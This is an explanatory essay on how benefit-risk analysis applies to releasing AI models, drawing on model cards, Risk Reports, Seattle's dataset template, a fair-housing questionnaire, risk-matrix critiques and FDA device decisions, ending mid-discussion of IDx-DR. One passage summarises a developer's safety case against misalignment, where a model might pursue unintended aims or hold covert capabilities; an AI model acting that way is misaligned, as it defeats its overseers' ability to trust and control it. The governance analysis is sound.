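# Benefit-risk analysis in the release of AI models

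## What a benefit-risk analysis is and which release documents contain one

A benefit-risk analysis is a written comparison of the expected benefits and harms of releasing an AI model, made to support a decision about the release. A developer with a finished model can withhold it or give it to a small group of vetted users, such as security firms or hospitals. It can also run the model on its own servers as a service, with safeguards (measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as filters on dangerous requests). Or it can publish the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify it. The analysis ends in a risk-benefit determination, which is a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

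Medical device regulators have long weighed a device's benefits against its risks. AI developers publish a good deal about what their models might do wrong, and they praise what their models can do, but they seldom weigh the two against each other in the same document.

### The release options

The four options are points on a longer scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the developer releases the training data and code along with the weights. The more open a system is, the easier it is for outside researchers to audit and the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. But keeping a model closed concentrates power, the first consideration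 on Solaiman's list, by leaving the model's abilities and the choice of how to use them with a few rich companies.

In a staged release, the developer moves along that scale in steps, checking for problems before each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked twelve days later. Anyone analysing a staged plan therefore has to allow for the chance that the model will become widely available earlier than planned.

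The biggest difference on the scale is between models whose developers keep the weights and models whose weights are released. A company that hosts its model can block a user, tighten a filter or switch the model off. Partnership on AI points out in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that after an open release, the original developer cannot decommission the systems that others build on the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards, so the analysis for an open-weight model has to cover the model without them, for as long as anyone runs it.

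Some people who may download a model still cannot use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the money, skill and tools to use it). It calculates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced numerical precision, took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost more than 200,000 dollars in chips alone. That cost keeps out some criminals and some university laboratories. Many of the other factors the paper lists also affect both benefits and risks. Local hosting gives a hospital privacy and a version of the model that stays the same, but it also lets a malicious user avoid monitoring. With a hosted service, the provider can monitor users, but the hospital gives up that privacy and stability.

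Developers may still use models that they withhold from the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes leading companies using their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, with risks that rules written for public release may miss. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had no current plans to release a stronger system it called Model 2. OpenAI was then slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. At the end of November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could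 catch up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the same announcement as a delay in training.

### The basic terms

The definitions below use a hypothetical example in which a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software and is considering a hosted release.

A benefit is an improvement someone gains from the release, such as hospital staff finding and repairing a flaw in their records system. A harm is a loss someone suffers from the release, such as a criminal finding the flaw first and locking the records for ransom. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome over a stated period, for example a 10% chance of one such attack in a year. Severity is how bad the outcome would be, for example $2 million in lost work.

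Expected harm combines these. For each possible harm, multiply likelihood by severity, then add up the results:

expected harm = (likelihood of harm 1 × severity of harm 1) + (likelihood of harm 2 × severity of harm 2) + …

If the release carries that 10% chance of an attack causing $2 million in harm and also a 1% chance of one causing $50 million, the expected harm is $200,000 plus $500,000, or $700,000 a year. Expected benefit is calculated the same way.

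Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards. If the developer adds a filter that stops four in five attacks of either size, the residual risk is 140,000 dollars a year. Absolute risk is the whole risk the model poses, whatever other models exist, so with the filter in place it is also 140,000 dollars a year.

The baseline is the situation without the release, and marginal risk is what the release adds to it. If a comparable model is already free to download, and half of the attacks would happen anyway with that model's help, the marginal risk is half of the $140,000, or $70,000 a year.

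The choice between absolute and marginal risk can decide the outcome. The argument for marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents no harm if attackers use another one instead. But if ten developers have similar models, each can correctly argue that its own contribution is small, even though the total is large and no one is held accountable for it. A less obvious error is to apply the baseline to only the risks or only the benefits. If the hospital's staff would have found six flaws in ten with the tools they already had, only the other four count as a benefit of the release. An analysis that compares marginal risks with total benefits is therefore biased towards release.

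Expected harm also has a weakness, which is that it equates a one-in-a-million chance of a 700-billion-dollar disaster with the two attacks above. Both come to 700,000 dollars, but few people would treat them as equivalent. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million probability for a new kind of model, either, and even coarser estimates are getting harder. In the passage quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities.

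Developers tend to handle the risk of catastrophic harm with capability thresholds, partly because they cannot estimate the probability of such harm. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or forbid release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found nine companies with such thresholds, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. When a model reaches a threshold, its benefits no longer count in the decision unless another part of the rules allows for them.

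### What the analysis has to answer

A useful analysis sets out the benefits and risks the developer expects from each release option separately, because both change with the option. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this point about AI as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, test and hold back their systems, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a developer can't judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks without specifying how the model will be released and with which safeguards. For example, the risks may outweigh the benefits if the model is released as a download, but not if it is offered as a monitored service.

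Methods for weighing benefits against risks vary widely. The city of Seattle used a scoring grid for its public datasets, and researchers working on open-weight models have proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. Most developers that weigh benefits against risks at all do it in prose. This lets them include considerations that nobody knows how to quantify, such as scientific progress or the concentration of power, but it makes it hard for readers to tell how much each consideration counted.

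A regulator decides whether a medical device can be released, but for a general-purpose model the company that built it nearly always decides. That company earns money from release, so it has a reason to find the benefits large. An outsider reading its analysis would want to see benefits to the public separated from benefits to the company, and to know who, if anyone, could have blocked the release.

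### The documents that come with a release

Five kinds of document get confused with one another, partly because their contents overlap.

| Document | What it contains | When it appears | Place of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use, training, test results and known limits of a model | With the model | Intended uses listed, nothing weighed |
| System card | A developer's fuller report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards | With a new model | Abilities described, seldom weighed |
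| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Before the decision it supports | Usually absent |
| Risk Report | Anthropic's assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models | Every three to six months | A risk-benefit determination is compulsory |
| Benefit-risk analysis | Expected benefits and harms of a release, compared | Before the release decision | One of its two halves |

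Model cards leave little room for benefits, as the template that the US standards agency NIST put out for comment in July 2026 shows. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes eight main fields for a model, and the basic version requires only the one that identifies the model. A more detailed version has a field for "risk and impact analyses", including known residual risks. NIST recommends filling it in only where someone has already publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to this model or a similar one, so the field is of little help with harms that have yet to occur. The nearest thing to a benefits field is an optional entry for the people who might benefit from the model or be affected by it, and the template has no place to compare benefits with risks. It also leaves out components outside the model, such as output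 filters, so for a hosted service it misses some of the safeguards on which residual risk depends.

System cards cover testing and safeguards more fully, and also include matters with no direct bearing on either. For instance, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites the Claude 4 System Card for the sources of the training data, which were public web pages, licensed material, paid contractors and users who had opted in. This information is useful for judging a model and can inform a benefit-risk analysis, but the reader has to do the analysis.

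Of the five documents, a safety case is the most explicitly structured as an argument. The developer states a conclusion, breaks it into claims and supports each one with evidence, so that a critic can see which claim to attack. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* does this in its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The chapter bases its argument on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists four ways the argument might be wrong. An argument of this kind includes benefits only implicitly, in the words "safe enough", since how much risk is tolerable presumably depends on what people get in return.

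Risk Reports differ from system cards in timing and scope. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, plus certain internal ones, and is not published with each new release. When Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not mention benefits at that point. The determination is therefore a periodic judgement on the company's whole range of models, and may not include the case for a particular release.

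### How far anyone must write one

In the United States, the law requires the Food and Drug Administration to weigh a high-risk medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury before approving it. The same requirement applies when the device is AI-based software.

The firmest requirement for general-purpose models is one that Anthropic has placed on itself. The version of its policy that it still listed as current on 2 December 2026 requires it to explain whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. The company calls the framework voluntary and can amend it. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the reports and hoped that other developers would copy them, but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they rely largely on self-reporting.

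Other documents recommend weighing benefits against risks or state it as an aim. Solaiman urges developers to weigh a list of considerations before release. Partnership on AI advises them to set rules for when a model should not be released at all, and to publish its risks and limitations. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's framework as a way to maximise benefits to society while guarding against the most serious risks, but this is an aim and does not require Meta to show how it compared the two.

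No rule appears to require a separate benefit-risk appendix for a general-purpose model. Even Anthropic's determination is part of a longer report. In the February 2026 edition, it comes near the end of the main text, after four pages on the benefits of the company's work. The American state laws have a different focus. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the statutes of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

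The proposals for new federal law have the same emphasis. The first of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a requirement to assess risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would change who decides whether a model can be released, and a government that blocked one would at least have to settle how much danger counts as unsafe.

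## Seattle's benefit-risk template for publishing datasets

Seattle publishes many of its records online, from building permits to emergency calls. Since 2016, a mayoral order has made city data "open by preference", meaning departments publish it after checking for privacy and security problems. To make those checks more consistent, the city hired the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, which designed a form for comparing the benefits and risks of publishing a dataset. The form is Appendix C, "Model Benefit-Risk Analysis", of the organisation's 2018 report on open data for the City of Seattle.

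"Model" here means a template for other cities to copy, not an AI model. Heath (2020) brought the form to readers in AI ethics by describing its five steps in *Research summary*, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Unlike most AI release documents, the form scores benefits on the same scale as risks and has a rule for turning the two scores into a decision.

### The five steps

In Step 1, a city official lists what the dataset contains. Names and social security numbers identify people directly. Birth dates and ZIP codes do so only in combination, and a dataset with nine or more such fields counts as a high or very high privacy risk. The official also notes sensitive information, such as health conditions, and anything that is hard to anonymise, such as photographs, locations and free text. In 2012, Philadelphia published gun permit appeals, including a free-text field where some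 applicants had explained that they carried large sums of cash at night. The resulting lawsuit cost the city $1.4 million.

Step 2 covers benefits. The official lists the likely uses of the data, notes whether they need individual records or only totals, and ticks the likely users, such as journalists, researchers and companies. Step 3 covers risks, with sixteen questions about harm to people identified from the data, harm to the city, errors and unfairness, and loss of public trust. The official also ticks who might misuse the data, from information brokers to nosy neighbours. The benefit step has a couple of examples but no comparable list of questions, so the official gets more help imagining harms than uses.

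The scoring is the same on both sides. The official picks one level for the size of the benefit or harm and another for its likelihood:

| Level | Size of benefit | Size of harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (10) | Several compelling and important uses | Several severe or catastrophic effects | Almost certain |
| High (8) | One compelling and important use | One severe or catastrophic effect | Highly likely |
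| Moderate (5) | Clear but less urgent use | Serious effect | Somewhat likely |
| Low (2) | Limited use | Limited effect | Unlikely |
| Very low (0) | Negligible use | Negligible effect | Highly unlikely |

A grid then combines size and likelihood into an overall level of benefit or risk:

| Likelihood | Very low size | Low size | Moderate size | High size | Very high size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
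| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| High | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |

In Step 4, the official looks up the two overall levels in a final grid:

| Benefit | Very low risk | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk | Very high risk |
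|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Open | Open | Limit access | Additional screening | Additional screening |
| High | Open | Limit access | Limit access | Additional screening | Additional screening |
| Moderate | Limit access | Limit access | Additional screening | Additional screening | Do not publish |
| Low | Limit access | Additional screening | Additional screening | Do not publish | Do not publish |
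| Very low | Additional screening | Additional screening | Do not publish | Do not publish | Do not publish |

"Open" means the city publishes the dataset for anyone to use. "Limit access" means publishing it with conditions, such as terms of service that forbid users from identifying people. Under "additional screening", people have to apply for the data, and the city might set up a review board or let researchers work only inside a secure system. "Do not publish" means the dataset stays closed unless the city can reduce the risk or has a policy reason to publish anyway. These outcomes roughly match the release options for an AI model: downloadable weights, a hosted service with terms of use, access for vetted users, and no release.

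"Additional screening" is the outcome in ten of the 25 cells, which cover very different datasets. A useless, harmless dataset gets the same outcome as one that is extremely valuable and extremely dangerous.

If the outcome is anything but "open", the official chooses safeguards and scores the dataset again. The form lists fourteen safeguards, with how each affects privacy and the usefulness of the data, and what it costs. Deleting a field, for example, costs little and removes the risk that the field created, but also removes everything people could have learned from it. Because the official re-scores benefits as well as risks, the decision takes into account what legitimate users lose from a safeguard. Decisions about releasing AI models should do the same, since a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some questions from biologists.

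Step 5 is for reasons to depart from the grid. The form's example is a list of elected officials' salaries, which is high-risk because it names individuals, but the public has a strong interest in seeing it. Under the final grid alone, the city could never open such a list, because a high risk leads to screening at best, however large the benefit. The official has to write down the reasons for any departure and should lean towards caution in borderline cases. A city can publish a dataset later, but it can't fully take back one it has already published, and the same is true of a model's weights.

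### The fire calls

The Forum tried the form on five datasets already on Seattle's website. One of them, Real Time Fire 911 Calls, lists emergency responses, and the city updates it every five minutes. Each entry has an address, coordinates, a date and time, and the type of response, such as an assault with weapons or a fire in a family home.

The list has no names, but neighbours can often work out who lives at an address. Residents and journalists can use it to check how the city responds to emergencies and see where incidents cluster. The City of Seattle report scores these benefits 5 for size and 8 for likelihood, a moderate benefit. However, a burglar or scammer could use the list to find people who have just had an emergency, and a medical call could reveal something private about a household. The report scores these risks 10 for size and 8 for likelihood, a very high risk. In the final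 grid, a moderate benefit and a very high risk lead to "do not publish".

However, much of this information was available elsewhere, because websites and phone apps broadcast the fire department's radio calls live, including the locations. The Forum acknowledged that the city's website was therefore unlikely to be the main way people were identified, though it thought a permanent, searchable record added to the danger over time. The scores of 10 and 8 appear to describe absolute risk, with little or no deduction for the broadcasts. But the Forum allowed for alternatives when it described the benefits, noting that researchers and other agencies probably had richer databases. An analysis that discounts the benefits for what is available elsewhere, but not the risks, is biased against release.

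This asymmetry exists partly because two datasets that are harmless separately can identify someone together. In Step 1, the official therefore treats the presence of the same details in other public datasets as raising the risk. For AI, the existence of a similar model usually lowers the marginal risk, so anyone borrowing the form would have to reverse that question.

The Forum left the choice of safeguards to the city, saying that outsiders could not replace the judgement of civic leaders and residents. It noted that Seattle's list of police calls gives locations only to the nearest hundred block, with no apparent loss of popularity. If the city did the same for fire calls and this made serious harm unlikely, a score of 2, the risk would fall to moderate and the outcome would improve to "additional screening". If the harm became highly unlikely, the outcome would be "limit access". No safeguard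 could move the list to "open", because the template never gives that outcome to a dataset with a moderate benefit.

That rule also restricts datasets that hardly anyone would worry about. Sold Fleet Equipment, a list of equipment the city has sold, was rated moderate benefit and low risk, so the recommendation was to limit access. In the grid, a low-risk dataset needs a very high benefit to be published without conditions, whereas under a policy of "open by preference" one would expect it to be published unless there was a reason to hold it back. Of the other three datasets, building permits came out as "additional screening", while an inventory of online communities and a set of road weather readings came out as "open".

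### An unlikely catastrophe counts as a low risk

Publishing fire calls could badly hurt a household or a neighbourhood. Some AI models could cause far greater harm, and the form handles such harm poorly. If an official rates a harm as catastrophic but highly unlikely, the first grid classes it as low risk, the same as a negligible harm that is almost certain. If the benefit is very high, both lead to "open".

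The order of the steps makes this worse. Once a dataset is rated "open", the official records the score and prepares to publish, without choosing safeguards or reaching the warning in Step 5 that publication is permanent. The form therefore never prompts anyone to reduce the chance of the catastrophe.

Tied risks can differ greatly in expected harm. An AI model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm has an expected harm of $100 million, about 100,000 times that of a model almost certain to cause $1,000 in harm. The form gives no figure for "highly unlikely", so an official could apply the term to a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

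The tie arises because swapping likelihood and size never changes the grid's result. The numerical scores don't break the tie. The official is never told to multiply them, but doing so produces almost the same grid, with products from 4 to 10 rated low, 16 to 40 moderate, 50 to 64 high, and 80 or more very high. The exceptions are pairs that contain a zero. For example, a catastrophe with a likelihood score of 0 has a product of 0, as if it could not happen.

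A small chance of a very large benefit, such as a cure for a major disease, likewise counts as a low benefit on the grid. AI developers often justify their work by benefits of this kind.

### The case against risk matrices

Grids like these are called risk matrices, and organisations use them in areas as different as road building and counter-terrorism. Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people may also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because they have to interpret words such as "severe" for themselves.

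It might seem that Seattle could solve its problem by changing the rating in one corner of the grid. A theorem of Cox's suggests otherwise. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the three requirements on which it rests:

- Every risk in the highest category must be larger than every risk in the lowest.
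- A small increase in both likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from the lowest category to the highest.
- Risks of equal size should get equal ratings, at least in the highest and lowest categories.

If a matrix meets all three, its whole bottom row (the least likely events) and its whole left column (the least severe) must be in the lowest category. The bottom row includes likelihoods all the way down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains some risks that are close to nothing, and the matrix gives each cell only one rating. Seattle's grid comes close to this pattern, with only "low" and "very low" in that row and column. A consistent matrix of this type would therefore have to rate unlikely catastrophes roughly as Seattle's does.

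Cox's most serious finding is that a risk matrix can be worse than picking at random when more severe hazards are less likely. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high and the rest as low. One hazard has a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05, so its risk, the product of the two, is 0.035. The matrix rates it medium because one of its two scores is high. Another hazard has a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35. Its risk is 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low because both scores are low.

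AI risks probably follow this pattern. Bad advice and petty fraud are common, and mass-casualty attacks are rare. Developers also concentrate many of their strongest safeguards on the worst harms, which makes those harms rarer still.

It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's argument using Canadian figures for twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. But the infections that the matrix rated medium still had larger calculated risks than those it rated low. The researchers got a wrong ranking only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones.

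Range compression did show up in the real data, where the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. HIV and TT virus both got the low rating, although HIV was in the top severity category and affected about one donor in a million, while TT virus was in the bottom severity category and affected three donors in ten. Seattle's matrix has the same kind of tie, but here the common, mild virus was the larger risk, by a factor of 30 by the researchers' figures, so a tie in a matrix can hide a difference in either direction.

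Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not rely on them alone. They also describe Levine's 2012 proposal to use logarithmic scales, where each step is, say, ten times the one before. On such a scale, Seattle's tie could be correct, because a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000. The scale would need enough steps to separate a $10 million harm from a $10 billion one, and the official would still have to decide whether the chance was nearer one in a hundred or one in a million.

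Krisper (2021) goes further in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discussing 24 problems with matrices and recommending fully quantitative methods instead. Such methods seem right for many everyday harms from AI, because developers can count incidents and estimate losses. Catastrophic risks are much harder to quantify because nobody can measure their probability. A form for AI models would probably need a separate rule for catastrophes, such as a capability threshold, so that developers could not justify a release solely by estimating that a catastrophe is unlikely.

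### Who fills in the form

The Forum meant officials to use the template without a team of statisticians, privacy lawyers or philosophers. When it asked for comments on a draft in 2017, four researchers at Harvard and MIT, Alexandra Wood, Micah Altman, Suso Baleato and Salil Vadhan, welcomed a standard form but thought it unreasonable to expect people without statistical training to judge benefits and risks one dataset at a time. They pointed to the draft's own examples, including Philadelphia's gun permits and Dallas police data that revealed the names of six people who had reported sexual assaults. They argued that a city with a reasonable policy could still release data like these if officials applied the policy case by case.

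Their main technical proposal was differential privacy, a mathematical standard under which the results of an analysis stay nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is included. Its protection doesn't depend on an official guessing which fields are sensitive or how someone might attack the data. The four also suggested a board of experts that cities across the country could share. The experts would work out how much privacy would be lost under each option, but the four considered the choice between privacy and openness political and thought the public should take part in it. They also asked for clearer guidance on which safeguards each score should require.

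The Future of Privacy Forum adopted some of this. In the final form, it corrected the account of differential privacy, cited the four researchers on giving different users different levels of access, and advised cities to bring in experts and provable privacy protections in the long term. But officials without that training still fill in the form and choose the safeguards.

Even specialists can make mistakes when they fill in long forms. In the Forum's worked examples, the fire calls entry gives the number of downloads for Sold Fleet Equipment, and the building permits entry includes a remark about temperature sensors. Both details seem to be left over from other entries. These mistakes don't affect the scores, but they suggest that a completed form is weak evidence that someone thought about each answer.

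The City of Seattle report gives the city's benefit-risk assessments the third of six maturity grades. At the time, officials wrote out the benefits and risks in full only for the most sensitive datasets, and they had no formal procedure for reassessing a dataset if, for example, a new way of identifying people appeared.

### A questionnaire for AI systems

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, designed a newer form with a similar purpose for organisations that use or buy AI systems in areas such as housing, lending and insurance. Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, a March 2026 post from the Alliance's research group, describes 60 scored questions in eight steps, though the instructions in NFHA's *AI Risk/Benefit Evaluation Framework* give the number as 61. The steps run from the model and the people it affects,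 through its data, algorithm and outputs, to fairness testing, consumer opportunity and legal compliance.

The questionnaire covers benefits more fully than Seattle's form does. Before writing it, the Responsible AI Lab reviewed existing impact assessments, including Canada's and Ontario's, and found that they concentrated on identifying risks and covered benefits too little for anyone to tell whether a system improved on the status quo. The questionnaire uses the status quo as a baseline for judging benefits, which Seattle's form lacks. A lender, for example, would have to ask whether an AI system treats applicants better than its present method does. One of the eight steps covers advancing fairness and consumer opportunity, so the user has to look for benefits to the public as well as to the company. Organisations are also supposed to repeat the assessment regularly, and whenever they retrain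 the model, change its use or receive new complaints.

Each question counts as either a risk or a benefit. The user adds up the benefit points (B) and the risk points (R) and calculates:

score = (B − R) / 2 + 69.5

B ranges from 28 to 94 and R from 33 to 102, so the score ranges from about 33 to 100. A score of 80 or more means the benefits may substantially outweigh the risks, a score below 50 means the risks may substantially outweigh the benefits, and anything in between counts as balanced. A dataset reaches the top band if B exceeds R by at least 21 points, but falls into the bottom band only if R exceeds B by more than 39. The Alliance doesn't explain this asymmetry, or why a point of benefit should cancel a point of risk.

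Another problem with adding up the questionnaire's points is that good answers can make up for almost any bad one. Seattle's final grid avoids this because a very high risk rules out "open" whatever the benefit. The questionnaire's lowest possible totals are 28 for benefit and 33 for risk, which suggests 61 questions worth at least one point each. If so, changing one answer from best to worst moves the final score by only about one point on average, and a system with a single intolerable flaw could still score well above 80.

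## AI medical devices: benefit-risk determinations by a regulator

The maker of a medical device has to convince an outside body, whereas an organisation that fills in Seattle's form or the housing questionnaire usually judges its own release. In the United States, that body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026. For some of these devices, the agency has published its reasons for concluding that the benefits outweigh the risks.

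### Which devices get a full determination

FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), a guidance document for companies and the agency's own reviewers, explains how the agency applies the legal standard of weighing probable benefit to health against probable risk of injury or illness. A benefit or risk generally counts as "probable" only if valid scientific evidence supports it. Because the benefit must be to health, the manufacturer's revenue doesn't count.

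The guidance covers two routes to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, while new kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, where a smaller benefit may be enough. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not apply to a third route, 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

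Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a briefing from a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, counts 86 AI devices authorised between April and June 2026, 84 by 510(k) and two by De Novo. According to FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI, but the two must have the same intended use and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

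Like the marginal-risk argument for AI models, a 510(k) review compares a new product with what is already available. If the FDA was too lenient with the first device of a kind, later ones may be held to the same low standard. In its guidance, the agency says one reason to consider De Novo devices carefully is that they may become the standard of comparison for others. It has also refused to drop the 510(k) review for four types of radiology software. In a letter quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it wrote that holding one clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient, let alone that its methods would suit every future device.

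The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires a benefit-risk determination for every device, even one that resembles an existing device. This determination is written by the manufacturer, not a public agency. The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the overall balance of benefits and risks, and show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. For most diagnostic software, an independent certification organisation called a notified body then checks the evidence.

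### What the FDA weighs

The 2019 guidance lists the factors its reviewers consider:

| Factor | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| Type of benefit | Longer life, better function or relief of symptoms; for a test, earlier diagnosis or less spread of disease |
| Size of benefit | How much patients' health or care improves |
| Probability of benefit | What share of patients benefit, and whether doctors can tell in advance who will |
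| Duration of benefit | Whether the device cures the patient or the treatment needs repeating |
| Harm | Severity, number, probability and duration of harmful events, including those from surgery |
| False results | Needless treatment after a false positive, missed treatment after a false negative |
| Uncertainty | How good the trials were, and whether their results apply to future patients |
| Alternatives | How well existing treatments or tests work, and their risks |
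| Patients' preferences | How much risk patients would accept in return for the benefit |
| Safeguards and later data | Warnings, training, narrower use, and studies after the device goes on sale |

Reviewers have a worksheet for these factors, but the guidance assigns no points or weights, so its examples are the best indication of how reviewers weigh the factors against each other. In one real case, an implanted heart monitor cut time in hospital for heart failure by about three days, but implanting it required a two-day stay. Similar devices offered a comparable benefit without an implant. The FDA decided that a net saving of one day did not justify the risk of surgical complications.

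In a hypothetical case, the agency would probably approve an implant even though the surgery carries a 1% chance of death. The patients have a severe chronic condition and have tried everything else, the implant has a 75% chance of helping them substantially, and most say they would take the risk.

Another hypothetical example shows why a regulator has to weigh benefits and harms as well as count them. A blood test sorts women with suspicious mammograms into those who need a biopsy now and those who can wait. In a study of 400 women, it catches 97 of 100 cancers. Of the 228 women with a negative result, 225 can avoid an immediate biopsy and three have a cancer that doctors would find later than they do now. The test avoids 75 immediate biopsies for each delayed diagnosis, but the FDA says it might still reject it, probably after consulting an advisory panel, because the company had not shown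 how many avoided biopsies are worth one delayed diagnosis and patients usually have little tolerance for such delays.

### The IDx-DR decision

Diabetes can damage the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, is best treated before the patient notices any loss of vision. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's surgery and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, without an eye specialist interpreting the images. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, this was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised. The FDA used the De Novo route, and its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, ends with a benefit-risk determination.

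The company, IDx, tested the software on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these without knowing the software's result, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

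Both the software and the experts produced a usable result for 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity (the share of real cases found) of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity (the share of people without the condition who are cleared) of 89.5%. The targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

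About 24% of the patients in the trial had the condition, partly because IDx sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary doctor's office. The table below converts the results into numbers of patients, first at the trial's prevalence and then at an assumed 10%. The second column uses the trial's estimates of sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%), adjusted for a group without the extra high-risk patients.

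| Per 1,000 patients with a result | 24% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 211 | 87 |
| Cases missed | 31 | 13 |
| Needless referrals | 79 | 84 |
| Correctly cleared | 679 | 816 |

At the lower prevalence, about half of the patients referred have the condition, compared with 73% in the trial, even though the software is about as accurate as it was there. About 4% of patients get no result because their photographs aren't good enough. According to the label, doctors should retest these patients or send them to a specialist.

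The FDA judged that early detection was a substantial benefit and that missed cases posed a low risk. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can find a case that the software missed, and the label includes advice for patients to keep seeing an eye specialist as usual. A false positive leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The camera poses minimal physical risk. The agency reached its decision without information on patients' preferences, which IDx had not supplied.

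The authorisation came with conditions, known as special controls. They include staff training, warnings that the software doesn't screen for other diseases, and a protocol for deciding which changes to the algorithm could affect safety. A large enough change requires a new submission.

### What the device added to existing care

The determination does not include an estimate of how many more cases doctors would find with IDx-DR than without it. Readers can make a rough one from a remark by FDA official Malvina Eydelman, quoted in Retinal Physician, that about half of people with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year.

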